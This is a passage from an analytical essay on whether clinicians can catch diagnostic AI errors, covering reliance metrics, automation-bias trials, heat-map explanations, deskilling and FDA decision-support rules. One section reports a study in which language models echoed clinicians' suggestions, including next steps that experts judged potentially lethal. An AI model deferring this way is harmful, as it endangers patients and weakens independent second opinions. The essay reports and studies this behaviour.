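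Hospitals also control their doctors less than licensees control their engineers. In the United States, a radiologist may belong to a separate company and read scans at home for several hospitals. Even the IAEA makes an exception for medicine, leaving the decision to expose a particular patient to radiation mainly to the practitioner's clinical judgement, because the patient is the one who benefits. If hospitals had to pay for every error, they might start telling radiologists when to overrule the software, as many doctors feared in 1993.

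Some evidence suggests that hospitals can be more open about mistakes when they handle claims centrally. In 2001 the University of Michigan's health system, which insures itself and its doctors, began admitting errors and offering compensation without waiting for a lawsuit. Kachalia and colleagues found in 2010 that new claims had fallen from about 7 to 4.5 a month per 100,000 patient visits and took less time to resolve. Malpractice claims were falling elsewhere in Michigan too, so the programme may explain only part of the fall. Patients could still sue, so the fall didn't depend on giving doctors immunity.

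Copying nuclear law's protection for suppliers would be a mistake. A nuclear licensee can test a robot against a concrete wall, but a hospital may not see enough patients with earlier brain surgery to learn how often the software misses bleeds in them. Price and Cohen would move liability from the hospital to a developer that keeps such information secret.

Hospitals could more usefully borrow the safety case. England's health service already requires organisations that introduce health software to write a clinical safety case, keep a log of hazards and appoint a clinician to oversee the work. For the bleed-detection software, the log might record that the software performs poorly on scans taken after brain surgery and that a second radiologist will read those scans. The hospital would then have to employ enough radiologists for these second readings.

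## Can clinicians catch the system's mistakes?

A radiologist's reading, whether first or second, protects patients from the software's mistakes only if she notices them. Much of the disagreement about responsibility depends on how often that happens. If she can usually tell wrong advice from right, it is fair to hold her responsible for following wrong advice. Doing so probably also makes patients safer, because she has a reason to check the advice and can do it well. If she usually can't, holding her responsible gives the family someone to blame but prevents few errors. It then seems better to hold the maker responsible, since it can reduce the software's errors, along with the hospital, since it decides how she works with the software.

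### Two measures of reliance

A doctor's accuracy with the software doesn't show whether she can catch its mistakes. If she accepted everything from a very accurate system, she would score well and catch nothing. Researchers learn more from the cases in which she and the AI start with different answers and one of them is right. They calculate two rates:

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is how often she adopts the AI's answer when she was wrong and the AI was right.
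- Relative self-reliance (RSR) is how often she keeps her own answer when she was right and the AI was wrong.

With perfectly appropriate reliance, both would be 100%. A doctor who always follows the AI has a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of 0%, and one who ignores it has the reverse. Together with how often each of them is right, the two rates give the accuracy of the doctor and the AI as a team:

team accuracy = P(both right) + P(only AI right) × RAIR + P(only clinician right) × RSR

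Here P means the proportion of all cases. The formula assumes that the clinician never changes a right answer when the AI agrees with it, and that when both are wrong, she doesn't reach the right answer afterwards.

### Citations that persuade

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured both rates in a trial with 46 physicians working in dermatology, published in August as *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first answering each one alone and then seeing the answer from CORA, a system that uses a language model to search medical texts and cites the passages behind its answer. The physician rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer and could then change their own.

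Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw CORA's advice. Across 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. When a physician was wrong and CORA was right, the physician switched to the right answer 64.3% of the time (relative AI reliance, or RAIR). When a physician was right and CORA was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 64.6% of the time (relative self-reliance, or RSR) and gave it up in the remaining third or so of cases.

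These averages combine very different results, depending on whether physicians thought any citation supported CORA's answer. RAIR was 77% when they thought at least one did and 34% when they thought none did, but RSR was only 35% with apparent support and 92% without it. Physicians often failed to notice when a cited passage was about the right disease or drug but did not establish the answer.

Chanda and colleagues did not randomise the citations. The physicians rated them after seeing CORA's answer, so a physician who already half believed it may have judged its sources generously. The RSR figures also come from only 48 decisions. Physicians kept the right answer in 8 of 23 decisions with apparent support and 23 of 25 without it. That difference is too large to attribute to chance, but it doesn't prove that the citations caused it. Some of the overall improvement may also have come from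 looking at the question again, since no group took a second look without CORA.

### How the check can weaken while the team improves

To see what these rates would mean for a hospital, suppose a clinician and an AI each diagnose the same 1,000 cases. The clinician is right in 80% and the AI in 90%, and their errors are independent. Both are right in 720 cases, the AI alone in 180, the clinician alone in 80, and neither in 20. The table applies different rates of reliance to these cases.

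| How she uses the AI | AI's right answers she adopts (of 180) | AI's errors she resists (of 80) | Cases the team gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 0 | 80 | 800 |
| Rates without a supporting citation (RAIR 34%, RSR 92%) | 61 | 74 | 855 |
| Overall rates in the trial (64%, 65%) | 115 | 52 | 887 |
| Rates with a supporting citation (77%, 35%) | 139 | 28 | 887 |
| Always follows it | 180 | 0 | 900 |
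| Perfect reliance | 180 | 80 | 980 |

With the rates for cited advice, the team gets 887 cases right, 32 more than with the rates for uncited advice, even though the clinician resists only 28 of the AI's errors instead of 74. With the trial's overall rates, the team also gets 887 right, but she resists nearly twice as many errors as with the cited-advice rates. A hospital that knew only the team's accuracy couldn't tell the weaker human check from the stronger one.

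The weaker check on cited advice matters more when the AI becomes less accurate. Suppose its accuracy falls to 75%, perhaps because of a bad update or because all the patients have had brain surgery. At the rates for cited advice, the clinician and the AI together would get about 785 cases right, fewer than the 800 she would get right alone. At the rates for uncited advice, they would get 835 right. A clinician who is used to an accurate system is least protected when its accuracy drops, and she may have no way of knowing about the drop.

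### When researchers plant the errors

*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) summarises an earlier experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a breast scan looks. Each scan came with a grade supposedly from an AI, but the researchers had deliberately made 12 of the 40 grades wrong. Inexperienced radiologists graded 79.7% of scans correctly when the suggested grade was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

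Experience helped, but even the experts misgraded more than half of the scans with false advice. These percentages aren't RSRs, because the radiologists didn't grade the same scans unaided first. They also don't measure how much harm a real product would do, because no sensible hospital would keep using software that was wrong 30% of the time.

Roy and colleagues report that, in earlier research by Povyakalo and colleagues on simpler mammography software, computer prompts raised the share of cancers detected by the least discriminating readers by 1.6 percentage points but lowered it by 14.5 points for the six most discriminating. This fits the formula, since a good reader makes fewer errors for the software to correct and has more right answers to abandon.

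AI's mistakes can still mislead doctors who have been trained in its use. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues gave physicians 75 minutes to work through six written cases, with optional access to ChatGPT. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that all 44 had completed a 20-hour course on AI and that about 70% consulted ChatGPT. Half the physicians received error-free suggestions. The other half received some suggestions with serious mistakes inserted, and they scored significantly lower. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped.

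Warnings about particular cases may work better than general training. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial from June 2026, tested 72 AI-trained physicians on six cases, three of which contained planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, beside each recommendation, a score and a traffic-light colour based on ratings by three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, though the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The warning would fail whenever the other models made the same mistake as ChatGPT.

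### When the errors are the system's own

In a large trial, pathologists using a good system did much less harm, but not because they were better at catching its errors. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked eight pathologists to diagnose 658 lung tissue cases with and without AI, at least four weeks apart. Accuracy was 83.2% without the AI and 91.7% with it, and junior pathologists gained 12.5 percentage points while senior ones gained 4.4. A right diagnosis became wrong in only 32 of 5,264 comparisons (0.6%), and in 12 of those the pathologist had switched to the AI's wrong answer.

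The AI was wrong in only 120 of the 5,264 comparisons (2.3%), which left little opportunity for harm. When it was wrong, the pathologist's final diagnosis matched its error 93 times and was right only 26 times. If all 26 correct diagnoses came from pathologists who had also been right unaided, those pathologists resisted 26 of the 38 errors they faced, an RSR of about 68%. That is close to what Chanda and colleagues found, but the true figure may be lower.

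In 81 of the 93 matching errors, the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI. An AI's real errors seem to cluster in cases that people also find difficult, whereas researchers can plant errors in cases most doctors would get right. Doctors in experiments with planted errors therefore have many more right answers to abandon, so these experiments probably exaggerate the harm from each wrong suggestion. But the lung trial also suggests that human oversight is limited. If the AI tends to err on cases that pathologists also find hard, they will often be unable to correct it, however independently they think.

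### Who should answer first

Wei and colleagues' suggestion that radiologists should read a scan before seeing the software's result has some experimental support. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), 19 veterinary radiologists used AI to help them find abnormalities in animals' X-rays. Those who had to record a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether the AI was right or wrong. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. Recording an answer first seems to have made them less willing to change their minds, but no better at judging the AI's advice.

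Whether stubbornness helps depends on how good the AI is. Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared the two orders in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, giving 70 American clinicians an hour for up to six written cases. Some saw a customised GPT-4's analysis before answering. Others answered first, using conventional resources such as Google and medical databases, and then pasted their answers into the system for a second opinion. In both groups the system then listed where the clinician and the AI agreed and disagreed, and criticised each diagnosis.

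Clinicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's analysis before giving their own and 82% when they saw it afterward, compared with 75% without it. The three-point difference between the two orders could be chance, and the trial was designed to detect only a difference of about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which would affect a patient most, the group that saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher. The AI alone scored 87%, so an arrangement that made clinicians follow it more closely would tend to raise their scores, though the same arrangement could lower them with a worse system.

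Getting the AI's opinion second didn't reliably protect the clinicians either. It improved their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps in 36% of cases and lowered them in 8%. A smaller study, *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), compared doctors who consulted an AI after diagnosing with doctors who used it while working through the case. Accuracy rose substantially in both groups.

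An AI's second opinion is also less independent when the AI can see the first one. In a sample of Everett and colleagues' cases, the AI's list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the AI went second, but only 3% when it went first. The instructions had told the AI to analyse the case independently.

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, gave 21 configurations of eight models 61 difficult published cases, first alone and then with a clinician's opinion. When the opinion came from an expert and included the right diagnosis, the models listed that diagnosis more often, by 20.4 percentage points on average. When the opinion left out the right diagnosis, they listed it 5.4 points less often. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, an older model, while one version of Gemini 3 Pro had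 no measurable drop. GPT-4o also repeated 78% of the proposed next steps that expert raters thought could kill the patient, and Gemini 3 Pro on its highest reasoning setting repeated 11%.

A doctor who hears her own idea back from the AI may take it as confirmation, but her errors and the AI's are no longer independent. In the invented example, if both were wrong in 60 cases instead of 20, with each as accurate as before, even perfect reliance would get only 940 cases right instead of 980. The doctor can avoid much of this problem by giving the AI the case without her diagnosis and comparing the two answers afterwards. Bleed-detection software already works this way because it receives only the scan, but doctors often tell a chatbot what they suspect. Lopez and colleagues found that telling the model the clinician was uncertain also helped.

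### Does responsibility make doctors check?

Those who would hold the clinician responsible often assume that she will check more carefully if she knows she has to answer for the result. Liu and Wu, in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested this with 96 physicians in an online experiment that ended in January 2026. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases, saw ChatGPT's diagnosis and reasons, and could then change their answer. Liu and Wu randomly assigned the physicians to four groups:

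- Physicians told that they bore full responsibility were right in 59.6% of cases.
- Those told that they shared it equally with the AI's developers were right in 49.6%.
- Those who received reminders of their responsibility when they and the AI disagreed were right in 71.7%.
- A control group with no such message was right in 59.2%.

Telling physicians they were fully responsible made almost no difference, which doesn't fit the first view well. The result for equal sharing doesn't fit the second view any better. Physicians told they shared responsibility equally were less accurate, though possibly by chance, and their confidence was a significantly worse guide to whether they were right. Liu and Wu suggest that people who share responsibility may put in less effort, though they didn't measure this.

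With only 24 physicians in each group, the effect of full responsibility could have been anything from a loss of nine points to a gain of nearly ten. An on-screen message is also a weak substitute for the prospect of losing a licence. The result for the timed reminders is more encouraging, because a hospital could add them to its software whatever the liability law. But physicians might start to ignore them after many disagreements.

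None of these experiments reproduces the pace of a busy hospital. Clinicians in Everett and colleagues' study spent more than ten minutes on each case, while an emergency radiologist may have a queue of scans and a surgeon on the phone. Checking advice takes longer than accepting it, so time pressure probably makes automation bias worse. In the lung trial, the AI cut the median time for a diagnosis from 95 seconds to 76. Guo and colleagues present this as a benefit, and it may well be one, but they can't tell how much of the saving came from seeing the answer sooner and how much from checking less.

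### Screening in routine use

Results from screening programmes are more reassuring because researchers can count the cancers that doctors and software miss between them. The best evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to have their mammograms read with AI support or by two radiologists in the usual way. The software sent most scans to a single radiologist and marked suspicious areas. *Augmentation or erosion?*, the review cited earlier on NHS claims, reports that radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading, and that their workload fell by 44%.

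The higher detection rate is more impressive because it was not followed by more cancers between screening rounds. There were 1.55 of these "interval" cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, and the two groups had the same rate of false alarms among healthy women. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, or how many of the extra cancers detected would never have caused harm.

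MASAI shows that radiologists and software together can do better than two radiologists without it. It doesn't show how often the radiologists corrected the software, though the hospital might reasonably care less about that if the women screened are better off. The design of the whole process, including which scans get a second reader, may have mattered as much as any individual's vigilance. That supports giving the hospital a good share of the responsibility, since it chooses the process.

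Good results from trials don't always carry over to ordinary practice. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, and AI software can mark possible polyps on the screen. In one randomised trial, the software raised the share of patients found to have an adenoma, a type of polyp that can become cancerous, from 40.4% to 54.8%. In about 17,600 procedures described in *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection*, the share was 29.5% with AI and 27.3% without it. The software made no significant difference to the detection of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous. The benefit looks much smaller than in the trial, although this comparison wasn't randomised, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

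The older mammography software had worse results than this in routine use. Roy and colleagues cite a study of American clinics by Fenton and colleagues, which used a common measure of how well a test separates people with cancer from people without it. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Clinics using the software scored 0.871, while clinics without it scored 0.919.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which a chatbot gathered information from patients before they saw a specialist. Specialists who received the chatbot's reports wrote notes almost indistinguishable from those of colleagues who didn't, which suggests that they weren't simply copying the reports. But the trial doesn't show whether they would have noticed a mistake in a report.

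### When the AI does better alone

In several of these studies, the clinicians would have scored higher by copying the AI. In Chanda and colleagues' trial, CORA was right in 87.5% of decisions, while the physicians using it were right in 82.6%. The lung AI was right in 97.7% of comparisons, while the pathologists using it were right in 91.7%. In a 2024 trial on open-ended diagnosis, physicians scored 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

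According to epocrates, a medical reference service, Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues argued in *JAMA* in August 2026 that AI alone may soon provide better care than physicians or "physician-controlled hybrids" in five basic cognitive tasks. If so, asking a doctor to check every output could harm patients.

A doctor's check improves on the AI only if she corrects more wrong answers than she rejects right ones. In the invented example, a doctor with a RAIR of 77% rejects about 41 right answers, so she would need to correct more than half of the AI's 80 errors to improve on it, and her RSR of 35% is too low for that.

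But most of the tests in which AI outperformed doctors were unfair to the doctors, because they took away an advantage doctors have in practice. A radiologist can find out information the software doesn't have, whereas a written case gives both of them everything relevant. The lung AI was also much less accurate at a task that the trial of pathologists left out, predicting whether cancer had spread to the lymph nodes. Among 300 patients whose cancer hadn't spread there, it wrongly predicted spread in 95.

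Clinicians with AI still tend to do better than clinicians without it. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) cites meta-analyses from 2026 that found this on average for several measures of diagnosis, though results varied widely and the risk of bias was substantial. The case for a human check is therefore weakest on tasks where the AI is very accurate and sees everything the doctor sees, and strongest where the doctor can gather information the AI lacks.

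### Loss of skill

A doctor who can catch the software's errors today may lose that ability if she stops practising without it. *Augmentation or erosion?* discusses a Polish study of doctors who had begun to use AI routinely in colonoscopy. They found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% when they worked without it afterwards. The study compared two periods and had no control group, so changes in the patients or the workload might explain some of the fall.

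A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it, and after the hospitals removed it. Inexperienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9% of patients at first, 39.5% with the AI and 36.3% afterwards. After adjustment for which doctor performed each procedure, their odds of finding one were about the same before the AI was introduced and after it was removed, so they seemed neither to have learned from the software nor to have become worse without it. For experienced doctors, the figures were 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%.

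The Norwegian study is better designed for this question because it followed the same doctors through all three phases. But it can't rule out a modest loss, because three of the seven inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer procedures after the AI was removed. Neither study can show what would happen to doctors who trained with AI from the start and never learned to work without it.

If a radiologist lost some of her skill because her hospital had her use the software every day, it would be hard to blame her alone for missing a bleed on the day the software failed. The hospital could check for this loss by having her read a sample of old scans without the software every few months. It would need to pay for her time and decide in advance what to do if her results got worse.

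## What clinicians need to know about a diagnostic system

A radiologist who has kept her skills still needs information about the software to judge when to overrule it, but people disagree about what kind. Some want an explanation of why the system gave a particular output, such as why it flagged one patch on a scan. Others want performance information, meaning how often the system is right, which patients its maker tested it on, and where it fails. A hospital can ask for both, but makers sometimes have to choose between a more accurate system and one that is easier to understand. The dispute also affects whether it is fair to make clinicians answer for results they can't inspect.

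### The case for seeing the reasons

An explanation can help a clinician combine the software's evidence with her own. Suppose the software reports an 80% chance that a bright patch is blood, and the radiologist knows that the patient had brain surgery last year. Surgery makes a harmless cause more likely, so she might want to lower the figure. But if the software has already detected signs of the surgery on the scan and adjusted for them, she would be counting the same fact twice. She can't tell from the number alone whether it has, but a colleague who gave her the same figure could easily tell her whether he had taken the surgery into account.

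Explanations can also reveal faults that accuracy tests miss. Researchers found that a model for predicting death from pneumonia rated people with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. The prediction was accurate because hospitals usually sent those patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment kept many of them alive. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have endangered patients with asthma. Tests against old records would not have exposed the problem, but a doctor who saw asthma listed as a reason for a low risk score would probably have objected. This danger is greater for risk scores than for bleed detection, because later treatment doesn't affect whether a scan shows blood.

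Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (2023), add that accurate software doesn't help patients if clinicians ignore it. People tend to reject an algorithm after seeing it make even a small mistake, and experts do so more than others, especially when they can't see how it works. Hatherley and colleagues conclude that a less accurate system could produce better results if doctors understood it.

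This is arithmetically possible. In the earlier invented example, a clinician who was right in 80% of cases used an AI that was right in 90%. If she was as sceptical of it as physicians were of advice without a supporting citation, she reached only 85.5%. A clearer system might be right in 85% of cases, but understanding it might let her adopt 80% of its useful corrections and keep 80% of her own right answers when it is wrong. She would then be right in 91.2% of cases. The argument therefore depends on whether explanations improve her judgement that much.

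### The case for tested performance

The philosopher Alex John London made the best-known case for the other side in 2019, arguing that doctors' theories about why treatments work are often less reliable than trials of whether they work. Surgeons used to treat breast cancer by removing the whole breast and the muscle beneath it, because they believed that taking out as much tissue as possible would stop the cancer from returning. The theory was sensible, but many women had disfiguring operations before trials showed that it was wrong. By London's reasoning, a patient with a brain bleed should prefer the software that finds more bleeds, even if no one can explain how it finds them. Hatherley and colleagues recount that London called a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" unless other benefits make up for the lost accuracy.

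In response to the asthma example, London argues that a hospital should test a system on the exact decision it will inform. That is the right test, but it is hard to run, because a hospital cannot send patients with pneumonia home to find out which of them die.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that current methods of explaining an AI system's output are unlikely to help with decisions about individual patients. They argue that rigorous validation, on both the developers' own data and data from elsewhere, would serve clinicians better, and they advise against requiring explanations.

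Their objection applies mainly to post hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the system has reached its answer. A model simple enough for people to follow doesn't need one. But many medical AI devices use models that nobody can follow, and *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2021) points out that requiring explanations for these would in practice mean requiring post hoc ones. Hatherley and colleagues, who defend understandable systems, largely agree that post hoc methods are weak. Such an explanation only approximates what the model did, and may describe the model's reasoning without giving a doctor any reason to think the answer is right.

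The usual post hoc explanation for a scan is a heat map, which colours the areas that most influenced the output. The map will probably highlight a bright patch whether the software has flagged a real bleed or mistaken a calcium deposit for blood, so the radiologist still has to decide what the patch is. The map is more useful when it highlights something irrelevant, such as the edge of the skull, because she then has good grounds to dismiss the flag. When the software misses a bleed, there is usually no map.

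Heat maps can also point to the wrong place. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2022) tested seven ways of producing them against human experts. The test covered ten conditions that doctors commonly diagnose on X-rays (Harvard Medical School, *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform*). All seven methods located abnormalities significantly worse than the experts did. The best one, Grad-CAM, trailed the experts most on abnormalities that were small or had complicated shapes. A thin bleed along the surface of the brain is often both, though the study did not include brain scans.

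### What trials of explanations have found

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a trial, published in 2023, in which Sarah Jabbour, Michael Sjoding, Jenna Wiens and colleagues tested whether heat maps protect clinicians from bad AI advice. The 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They reviewed written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, along with chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were as causes. They did two cases without AI and six with an AI model's ratings, which the researchers had deliberately biased in three of the six. Half the participants also saw heat maps.

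| What the clinicians saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% |
| Ordinary AI | 75.9% |
| Ordinary AI with a heat map | 77.4% |
| Biased AI | 61.7% |
| Biased AI with a heat map | 63.9% |

The biased advice lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by about 11 percentage points, and adding heat maps raised it by about two. That gain could easily be chance, since the true effect might be anything from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. Heat maps might help a little, but a hospital couldn't rely on them to protect patients from a biased system.

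A smaller experiment on brain scans also found little benefit from explaining an AI's predictions. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, describes 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 MRI scans unaided, then with an AI's prediction, then with a heat map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the map, but the gain from adding the map was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its 51 studies as having a low risk of bias. One of the eight was a survey in which 97 clinicians rated Grad-CAM heat maps highly for clarity and trustworthiness. Since Grad-CAM did worse than experts at finding abnormalities on chest X-rays, clinicians' approval is weak evidence that an explanation helps them.

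Some studies have more encouraging results. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) gave participants only correct advice, so anything that made them more willing to follow the AI would have raised their scores, even a persuasive but empty explanation. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 57 studies and found 11 in which clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence. One of the 11 was a fairer test because it mixed right and wrong recommendations, and clinicians who received explanations did better overall at accepting the right ones and rejecting the wrong ones. In three of the 11, though, clinicians sometimes relied on the AI too much, particularly when they found an explanation very reassuring or were short of time.

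These mixed results make more sense if explanations help only when they are easy to check. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* cites research suggesting that explanations reduce overreliance when they make it easier to verify an answer than to accept it blindly. A radiologist can check a marker on a scan in a second or two by looking at the spot, but a page of reasoning about the same patch may take her longer to check than the scan itself. Citations should also be easy to check, but the earlier trial of CORA found that physicians often accept a passage that merely looks relevant.

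There is even less evidence about performance information. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* lists confidence scores and feedback on a system's performance among the factors that affect trust, but doesn't isolate the effect of either. The trial of behavioural nudges combined benchmark accuracy with a rating of each recommendation, so nobody can tell which raised the doctors' scores. Knowing that a system misses 5% of bleeds may not change how a doctor reads scans.

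The validation that Ghassemi and colleagues recommend can help even if the radiologist never reads the results, because it can lead a hospital to reject a bad product or the maker to fix it. An explanation that appears beside each scan can help only if she uses it.

### What clinicians ask for

Clinicians want to know some things about a diagnostic system long before it flags a case. In *Hello AI* (2019), Winter, Wilcox and colleagues interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them an AI's predictions for prostate cancer. Besides the reasons for individual predictions, the pathologists wanted to know the system's strengths and limitations, what its designers had optimised it for, and its "point of view", such as whether it tended to be strict or lenient. They compared this to knowing a colleague's habits before asking for a second opinion.

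A system's purpose affects how clinicians should interpret its output. Some of the pathologists expected a system to be as accurate as possible. Others wanted it only to draw their attention to suspicious areas, which they would examine themselves, so they would tolerate many false alarms. If a radiologist thinks her software flags even slightly suspicious areas, but the maker set a high threshold to reduce false alarms, she will be too reassured by a scan without a flag.

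Schor, Kallina and colleagues (2024) found something similar in *Meaningful Transparency for Clinicians*. They tested recommendations from earlier research on explainable AI in discussions with 15 gynaecologists in Britain and the Netherlands about a model that helps diagnose ovarian cancer. Before a hospital introduced the tool, the gynaecologists particularly wanted to know its purpose, its role and the thinking behind it. Members of a clinical team also used information differently, so a single document would not have suited them all.

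The panel at Geneva University Hospitals, whose average ratings for five kinds of clinical AI appeared earlier, produced the most detailed list of demands. Only 11 of its 31 members were health professionals. The others included patients, carers, medical students, software developers and administrative staff. Of the 29 who answered the first questionnaire, 13 had never heard of AI transparency, though 25 considered it important or very important.

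When the panel sorted possible measures by importance, 84% called it essential to be able to request human review of an automated decision. For an explanation of the deciding factors, the system's confidence and documentation of its training data, the share was 68% each. Only 32% called reports on performance and bias essential. The gap between these reports and the other measures was smaller when the panel considered a system that proposes a diagnosis. On the same 10-point scale, the average minimum was 9.1 for confidence, 8.9 for the deciding factors, 8.8 for audit logs and 8.2 for performance and bias reports.

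In these results, the panel seems to favour explanations over performance information, but it didn't have to give up any accuracy to get them. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study in which citizens' juries did weigh explanations against accuracy, and jurors were less inclined to put explanations first in healthcare than in other fields. A briefing of up to 20 minutes on what explanation methods can and can't do made almost no difference to the Geneva panel's ratings, though a longer one might have.

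The panel also judged 151 practical proposals. It accepted 79 unchanged and rejected only two outright. One of the two was to record in a patient's prescription or care plan that the AI had been involved. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* doesn't give the panel's reasons, and the decision is surprising because the panel wanted audit logs. It may have preferred to keep technical records out of a document that patients and other clinicians read.

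These studies report what people want to know, but none measured whether clinicians made better decisions once they had that information. Cai, Winter and colleagues (2021) came closer in *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants*, where they gave pathologists introductory materials in a study deployment. The materials affected how the pathologists used the assistant, which at least suggests that clinicians read information they receive before first use.

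### The American test for unregulated software

American law makes a clinician's ability to check advice part of the test for whether a regulator checks the software. In 2016 Congress exempted some software for health professionals from regulation as a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the Food and Drug Administration reissued on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets the exemption. Software has to meet all four criteria:

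1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a diagnostic test or sensor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

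Bleed-detection software always counts as a device because it analyses an image, and so fails the first criterion. The FDA gives almost exactly this example, software that examines images to tell a stroke caused by a bleed from one caused by a blockage. Explaining the output better might help the software meet the fourth criterion, but it would still be a device. This is slightly odd, since the radiologist has the scan in front of her and can check the basis of the flag better than most doctors can check the basis of a software recommendation. But it means that the FDA examines the software too, which is good if she often misses the software's mistakes.

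A small difference in what software does can determine whether it is regulated as a device. Software that takes a radiologist's written findings and proposes a summary with a diagnosis may not be regulated, but it is if it also measures something on the image. Software that uses a radiologist's report on a suspected stroke to recommend a particular drug is also a device, because it directs treatment and the decision is urgent.

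One of two relevant changes in the FDA's January guidance concerns software that offers a doctor only one option. The 2022 version required more than one. The FDA now says it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes such software as exempt, but the FDA has said only that it doesn't plan to enforce the rules, and it could change that policy without a new law.

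The FDA also moved its discussion of automation bias from the third criterion to the fourth. To decide whether a doctor could review the software's advice independently, it now considers whether she would have time and how much of the task the software automates. Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion. The first version of the new guidance, issued on 6 January, still mentioned urgency under the third criterion too, which National Law Review thought might be an oversight. The FDA removed the reference three weeks later. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) points out that the agency still hasn't defined "time-critical". One of the FDA's examples allows software to predict a patient's future risk of heart trouble but not the risk within the next 24 hours.

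To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that makers tell doctors:

- what the software is for, and which users and patients it is meant for
- what information it needs about a patient, and of what quality
- in plain language, how the maker developed and tested it, including the data it used, the results of clinical studies, and any groups of patients in whom performance varies widely or is unknown
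- for each patient, the relevant facts behind the recommendation, and any data that were missing, damaged or unexpected.

Clinicians mostly need performance information, with some explanation of the individual case. The FDA doesn't expect doctors to follow every calculation, and it warns makers against overloading them, but a large number of training cases isn't enough. In one of its examples, a maker trains software on 100,000 cases from ten clinics to suggest next steps after a mammogram. The FDA considers this software a medical device because the maker doesn't tell doctors which parts of the patient's record the software uses, which factors influenced its suggestions, or whether the test data were independent of the training data.

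These recommendations aren't binding, and they describe how software can be exempt from regulation, so they don't apply to a bleed detector. A separate federal rule covers the labels of software that moves urgent scans up the queue. Makers must describe situations in which the software may fail and summarise their test results, broken down by factors such as the type of lesion and the scanner. The rule doesn't mention earlier brain surgery. A maker that never tested the software separately on patients who had had brain surgery would have no 60% figure to put on the label, and the radiologist might take its absence as reassurance.

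### Does being able to review mean reviewing?

Under the fourth criterion, the maker has to intend for doctors to be able to review the system's recommendations, but it doesn't have to show that they do. The FDA says only that some developers may need to test whether doctors can use the information.

The evidence suggests that many doctors won't review a diagnostic system's output well. Physicians using CORA could read the passages behind every answer, but they still gave up about a third of their correct answers when CORA was wrong. In Jabbour and colleagues' trial, clinicians had the patient's X-ray, history and test results, which were all they needed to reject the biased advice, yet their accuracy fell by about 11 points.

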